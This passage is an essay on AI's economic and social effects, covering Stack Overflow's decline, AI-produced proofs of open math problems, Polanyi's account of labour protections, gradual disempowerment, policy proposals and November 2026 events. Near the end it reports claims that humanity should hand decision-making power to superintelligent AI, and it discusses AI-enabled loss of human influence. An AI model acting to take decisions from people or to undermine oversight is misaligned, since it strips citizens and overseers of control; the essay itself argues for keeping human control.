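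Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs separated ChatGPT's effect from the older decline by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25% relative to those sites. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT caused the relative drop in those six months, but not that it caused everything that has happened since.

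Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no similar fall in programmers' communities on Reddit, a discussion site where people also chat, joke and complain. On Stack Overflow, moderators closed questions that seemed vague or repetitive, and many beginners found the site unfriendly. AI may thus have replaced other people more easily as a source of answers than as company.

Most programmers probably gained, since they now get answers in seconds without being scolded. But a chatbot's answer usually reaches one person, while an answer on Stack Overflow stayed public for anyone with the same problem. AI companies also used those public answers to train their models. As fewer people post, the next generation of programmers will have fewer public answers from strangers to learn from, and experts have one less place to earn a reputation by helping others.

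### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics has changed much more in much less time. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

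On 6 October, OpenAI made the largest single release, with results on 372 of about 4,000 open math problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. It adds that 42% of the results come with a complete computer-checked proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A doctoral student might spend years on one such problem. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

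In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI companies' race to solve problems is harming the subject. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

For generations, they argue, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it was clear enough for a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems that would teach their students something. Solutions were a good measure of understanding because nobody could find them without understanding the problem. A company can now use AI to produce solutions much faster than anyone can absorb them, and often announces them too hastily to explain the methods or credit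 the earlier work behind them.

GDP might fail as a measure of welfare in the same way if most people stopped living on wages.

Younger mathematicians have more to lose than medallists do. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before the October release. The survey measured expectations rather than job losses, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But expectations alone can do damage, because students who leave academia now won't be there to supervise the next generation.

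Mathematicians arguably also gain from AI. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane that had been open since 1946. A week later, people had adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that one of his favourite tricks appeared in the solutions to two very different October problems. He was stunned, but he also learned something about his own idea. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best public models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

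In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' idea of understanding. He argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts, and that they already accept proofs too long for any one person to take in. He expects groups of people to interpret what AI produces. This is plausible for a few important proofs but harder to imagine for hundreds released in a day, unless somebody pays people to read them.

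Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, once hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones. That would have left what he called, in a post quoted by Quanta Magazine (2026), "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that showed the limits of our knowledge. AI could have been ideal for this, but it has also started on the core problems.

Few mathematicians want to ban AI. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call it a natural continuation of earlier tools and want people to use it to extend human thought. They say competition makes everyone feel they have to adopt AI before they have worked out what they want from it. At the time, they thought deep conjectures were still beyond a fully autonomous AI. Within months this was no longer true, so the profession had little time to agree on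 new customs.

In June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which called for action on the problems AI was causing. The medallists' declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, and less than four weeks after it, OpenAI released 372 results. This supports the steering claim, because the profession's most respected members objected publicly and the pace didn't slow. But it isn't a strong test, because mathematicians have no legal power over who proves theorems, and they were divided. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), one group's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" was widely mocked.

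djbinder compares mathematicians with professional Go players, who could keep playing one another after a machine beat their champions. A theorem needs proving only once, so mathematicians can't carry on in quite the same way. They could spend more of their time explaining proofs and putting the ideas to use. Aaronson has no doubt that people who understood all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some of them practical, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. He also mentions the alternative, which is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI too. Engineers could then go on getting better mathematics every year from a subject that hardly anyone still learned well enough to add to.

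## Whether societies can bring the economy back under their values

Mathematicians who objected to the race between AI companies in 2026 had no legal power over those companies. English mill workers in 1830 had little more power over their employers, and hardly any could vote. Yet over the next hundred years, workers in most industrial countries won shorter hours, safer factories, pensions and unemployment insurance. If they could bring a fast-growing economy partly under their values, people might be able to do it again.

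The best-known account of how this happened is *The Great Transformation* (1944), by the economic historian Karl Polanyi. He defined a commodity as something people produce to sell, such as cloth. He called labour, land and money "fictitious" commodities because people buy and sell them but don't produce them for that purpose. Labour is part of somebody's life, land is part of nature, and money is a token that banks and governments create. A merchant can store unsold cloth, but a weaver who can't sell his labour still has to eat. Polanyi thought a society that let prices alone decide what happened to its people and land would destroy itself.

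Polanyi connected this danger to machinery. A merchant who bought cloth from cottagers lost little if wool ran short for a month, but a factory owner loses money whenever his expensive machines stand idle. He therefore needs to be able to buy labour and materials at any time. Polanyi thought the idea of a market economy was bound to take hold once a trading society began to use such machines, though he did not think machines alone had created that economy.

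Polanyi argued that markets kept expanding while a countermovement limited what they could do to people, land and money, a process he called the double movement. Factory laws and trade unions protected workers, tariffs protected farmers from cheap foreign grain, and central banks protected businesses from sudden shortages of money.

### The English case

From the late fifteenth century, English landlords fenced off fields and commons and turned ploughland into pasture, because wool paid better than grain and sheep needed few workers. Polanyi praised the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs for slowing enclosure. He complained that economists judged it by its final result, when the harm depended on how fast people lost their living compared with how fast they could find another.

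Suppose a district loses 1,000 farm jobs to sheep grazing, and 50 people a year can find other work. If the jobs disappear over 20 years, nobody has to wait for new work. If they disappear over five years, 750 people are out of work at the end of the fifth year, and the last of them waits another 15 years. The district ends up with the same number of sheep in both cases, but in the second its people spend a combined total of about 7,500 years out of work.

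Polanyi may have given the Tudors too much credit for slowing enclosure. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that landlords enclosed only about 2% of England in the sixteenth century, compared with 24% in the seventeenth. That could mean the Tudor laws worked, but England's population was also growing, which raised the price of grain and gave landlords less reason to switch to sheep.

In May 1795, magistrates met in Speenhamland, Berkshire, and set a minimum income for the poor that rose with the price of bread. When a gallon loaf cost a shilling, a labourer was to have three shillings a week, plus one shilling and sixpence for his wife and for each child. A couple with three children would therefore get nine shillings. If the man earned seven, the parish added two. If his employer cut his pay to five, the parish added four.

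Polanyi believed this generous scheme had ruined the people it was meant to help. Employers could cut wages because the parish made up the difference, labourers gained nothing by working well, and much of the rural population came to live on relief. He thought unions might have turned the scheme to the workers' advantage, but the law banned them at the time. In 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law that aimed to make healthy people enter a workhouse if they wanted help. In his account, this law gave England its first competitive labour market and almost immediately set off a reaction against that market.

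Much of the Speenhamland story is wrong. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) brings together forty years of research on it. Few parishes used the bread scale for long, and a study of sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself found none that used it in the period up to 1834. In more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, spending on relief rose and fell with the price of wheat, so people did not just get used to relief and stay on it. English wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men in farming grew by only about 8% between 1811 and 1831. This would hardly have been possible if labourers had stopped working properly.

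The mistake came largely from a Royal Commission whose 1834 report relied on stories from local officials, most of them clergymen. Hardly anybody asked the people who received relief. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole warned Polanyi in 1943 that he was greatly exaggerating how widespread the system was, but the manuscript had already gone to the publisher.

The error persisted. When Richard Nixon was considering a guaranteed income for poor families, an aide circulated extracts from Polanyi on Speenhamland, and Nixon asked for the history to be checked. The Senate eventually defeated the plan. Speenhamland is equally poor evidence against paying everyone an income after they lose their jobs to AI.

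According to the economic historian George Boyer, the early critics of poor relief did not try to find out why parishes had adopted it. Block and Somers describe two good reasons. The first was the threat of unrest. In 1795 hungry crowds were seizing grain from bakers and dealers, and France had just had a revolution. The second came later, when farmers in the south-east had little work to offer in winter but needed their labourers for the harvest. Without relief, many labourers would have left for the towns, so parishes provided it partly to keep them.

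Parliament first limited the hours of mill apprentices in 1802, long before the new Poor Law, so the Factory Acts don't fit a neat sequence either. The early acts had little effect because nobody enforced them properly. The 1833 act provided for inspectors, banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. The 1847 act limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day. Since the mills could hardly run without them, many men's hours fell too.

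Most mill workers still had no vote in 1847. They had campaigned for years, but they also benefited from allies in Parliament, including John Fielden, who owned cotton mills himself, and landowners angry with manufacturers over the repeal of grain tariffs.

### Where the reaction got its force

From the 1870s, protection spread across the industrial world. Within about a dozen years, Germany went from removing tariffs to having high ones, along with a system of social insurance. Polanyi pointed out that countries with very different governments and traditions had all moved the same way. This is his best evidence that protection met a real need, whereas free traders blamed it on selfish lobbies and soft-hearted politicians.

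But a need for protection doesn't produce it. Polanyi himself wrote that "unspeakable suffering ensued" where foreign powers forced markets on colonised people who had no means of protecting themselves. Colonial plantations needed workers too, so being needed was not enough. European workers also had ways to make refusal expensive:

- **Strikes.** In 1912 around a million British coal miners stopped work, and Parliament passed a minimum wage law for them within about a month.
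- **Votes.** Britain gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, and introduced old-age pensions in 1908.
- **Armies of citizens.** So many volunteers for the Boer War were unfit to serve that the government began to worry about children's diets, and Parliament allowed free school meals in 1906. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries which raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that did not.
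- **Elites who needed workers or feared them.** A factory owner loses money in a riot as well as in a strike, so he may prefer to pay for a pension.

Polanyi thought that protection of this kind was ultimately incompatible with a self-regulating market, and he blamed the conflict between them for much of the disaster of the 1930s. In the decades after he wrote, however, Western Europe combined large welfare states with rapid growth, which suggests that markets and protection can last together, though its workers then had strong unions and full employment.

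### Which of these AI weakens

AI weakens strikes most directly, because a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers. A few groups of workers would keep their bargaining power for some time. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that one company in Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, using equipment that only one Dutch company supplies. A strike there could hold up the whole industry, but the strikers might well use it to raise their own pay.

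Governments with autonomous weapons and farmers with harvesting robots would likewise have less reason to keep people fed. But people don't need jobs to vote, so they could lose all their economic leverage and still outvote the owners of the machines, provided the state could make those owners obey.

Carvalho gives an unusual reason to doubt that societies could bring the economy back under their values. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays tax and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, have them grow food on its own land, and stop buying and selling, which would leave no sales, wages or profits to tax. Measured GDP could fall even while the family lived better. Carvalho adds that a feudal lord at least had to know his steward, butcher and blacksmith, while this family could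 live without meeting anyone outside its class.

The tax problem seems easier to solve than he suggests. England taxed fireplaces from 1662 and windows from 1696 because officials could count them. A government could tax land or robots in the same way, but it would still need the power to collect from people with private robots. Other countries would also find it hard to tax AI companies based in the United States, at a time when their own income tax receipts were falling and more people needed help.

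Governments may also become less afraid of their citizens. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduce it. But he says disagreement among the powerful can protect citizens in a way that doesn't depend on their work. Citizens may have to rely on one elite faction to help them against another, as English mill workers did in 1847. He fears that AI could remove this protection too, by giving the powerful a shared interest in doing without elections.

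### Would people really sit still?

The gradual disempowerment argument holds that people lose influence as they lose their roles in the economy. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that such scenarios describe people as onlookers. He points out that the feedback in them runs only one way, with each loss making the next more likely. He expects some of the feedback to counter these losses, as people notice what is happening, disagree about what it means and organise.

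How people understand a technology can matter as much as what it does. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may join a movement against it even if the layoffs had another cause. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. People attached to AI companions might join the loyalists, while others might rebel against machines that seem to tell them how to live.

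He also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. A worldwide and permanent loss of human influence would require all three to fail.

Jedlička's most original idea is what he calls a social singularity. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for the point at which AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms society. He thinks that expecting this point could cause a social upheaval before it arrives, one large enough to redirect or stop the technology. This matters because the protections Polanyi described mostly came after the damage, while people who act on a forecast can use their leverage while they still have it.

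Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when few of them had yet lost work to it. After a 148-day strike, they got a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. But the contract doesn't stop studios from commissioning fewer scripts.

Jedlička's older examples are less encouraging. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers and hanged some of the machine-breakers. In 1830 farm workers across southern England destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots, and courts transported hundreds of them to Australia. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The riots therefore had a political effect, though hardly the one the rioters wanted. The reform passed in 1832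 gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and the Parliament it produced cut poor relief two years later.

Jedlička accepts that authorities might suppress a revolt and become stronger, and that a gradual decline could continue for years before anything interrupted it. He doesn't claim to predict which mechanism will prevail. He argues convincingly that the path is unlikely to be smooth, but conflict alone doesn't give people back their influence. Kulveit and his co-authors can reply that automated police would put down a revolt. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people organise before governments can do without human police and soldiers.

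### What would people be trying to protect?

*Antiqua et nova*, a document that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, calls AI a product of human intelligence, not a form of it, because people think with their bodies and in relationships with others. It says technology should not increasingly replace human work, which it treats as part of how people develop and contribute to their communities. It also says AI may help doctors but should not replace the relationship between patients and the people who care for them.

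By this standard, an old man whom machines look after perfectly could still lack something, even if he has stopped missing it. Many non-Catholics would agree, and many would say he should decide for himself. The document also cannot make a company comply. But the Church has taken part in such a countermovement before. Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers encouraged Catholic unions and political parties across Europe, and Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of that letter.

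### Proposals and where they could fail

**Broad ownership of AI capital** would give people an income whether or not anyone needed their work. It would not address the loss of work itself, and its main weakness is that people may not keep what they are given. Russia gave privatisation vouchers to about 145 million citizens from 1992. Many sold them cheaply or put them in funds that collapsed, and ownership soon became concentrated.

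A public fund avoids this because nobody can sell their share. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's highest court later ruled that he could. Alaskans can vote a governor out, but people who depended on a fund in another country couldn't. Even a secure fund would shrink relative to the economy if it paid out much of its return.

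**Steering innovation** is meant to keep people useful. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call this "machine usefulness", which means designing AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them. A government can encourage this through research grants and taxes. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. This gap rewards firms for automating even when the machine is no better than the worker.

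Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have worked out when steering innovation is worth its cost. Suppose one invention would raise owners' income by 150 and cut workers' income by 50, while another would raise workers' income by 60 and leave owners' income unchanged. The first adds more in total, and if the government could transfer money without waste, it could give workers 110 of the owners' gain, leaving workers 60 better off and owners 40 better off. But if a third of any transfer is wasted, owners must give up 165 for workers to receive 110, which leaves owners 15 worse off than before. The second invention is then the better choice.

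Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology in favour of workers becomes more valuable as labour starts to lose its value, but less valuable once labour has lost most of it. Redistribution and steering technology towards well-being then make more sense. Steering in favour of workers is therefore mainly a policy for the transition. Carvalho notes that Acemoglu and Johnson, in their 2023 book, did not expect AI to advance enough to cause mass joblessness. That assumption looks much less safe now. A country that steers technology also has to compete with countries that don't.

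**Post-growth policy** would change the economy's goal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that rich countries stop pursuing GDP growth and aim to give everyone enough without exceeding environmental limits. It recommends capping data centres' energy use, turning the main AI laboratories into non-profits, and favouring AI tools over agents that act by themselves. It also recommends guaranteed jobs over a basic income because money alone might leave people without a purpose.

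They have some evidence for that worry. Across 417 occupations, they compared how satisfying and meaningful people found their jobs with how easily machines could do them. By estimates from 2013, the jobs most at risk tended to be less satisfying. By estimates from 2023, that pattern had weakened or even reversed, because language models can do parts of teachers' and therapists' work. But these estimates measure exposure to AI, not its effect on job satisfaction, and a teacher who hands over the marking may enjoy the job more.

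O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developing AI in a growing economy trains it to pursue endless growth. Companies train models to answer questions and finish tasks, and nobody has shown that this also teaches them to pursue growth. The case they make for energy caps is stronger, because people and machines would compete for land and power. A cap would leave more for households, but a country that adopted one alone would give up growth every year while its rivals expanded.

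**International limits** address that problem by restraining the rivals too. Match factories once used white phosphorus, which rotted their workers' jaws, and manufacturers said they would lose trade if only their own country banned it. In 1906 several European governments agreed in Berne to ban such matches, and others joined later. It helped that chemists had already found a safer substitute at a similar price.

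AI has no such substitute. It depends on chips from very few factories, which inspectors could monitor, but a limit on chips becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer. Carvalho doesn't expect governments to slow AI. He quotes Polanyi's advice to slow change "if possible" when it comes too fast, but calls slowing AI unwise and nearly impossible.

He would rather limit the power it creates. He wants competition authorities to look beyond market share, because someone who buys 51% of a company can have it buy 51% of others, and so on. After three layers, that person could control firms worth $300 billion while owning only about 30% of their value. He would also choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose officials, since a rich company can't fund the career of someone who didn't run for office. The company could still offer that person a job afterwards. He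 also wants other democracies to build their own AI so that they don't depend on the United States, but this would add competitors to the race.

### Two tests in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

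In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of waiting (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic might do with the time to make its own systems safer. Anthropic can't give orders to its competitors, as the Tudor monarchs could to every landlord in England, so we would expect a small effect when it pauses one part of its work and they continue.

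The other test was an argument about whether humans or AI should be in charge. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

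Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

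Quarrels like this among powerful people have helped ordinary people before, and this one pushed all three companies to defend human control in public. The companies are also competitors with products to sell, and all are building systems that take over decisions. None of them committed in these statements to leaving any particular decision to people.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single car but is harder to apply to a benefits office. An AI system that decides one family's claim is completing a task, but one that decides every claim in the country has much the same power over the poor as the magistrates and parish officers of 1795, even if Parliament wrote the rules. Elected politicians could keep the right to overrule it, but they would also need staff who could still judge claims themselves.
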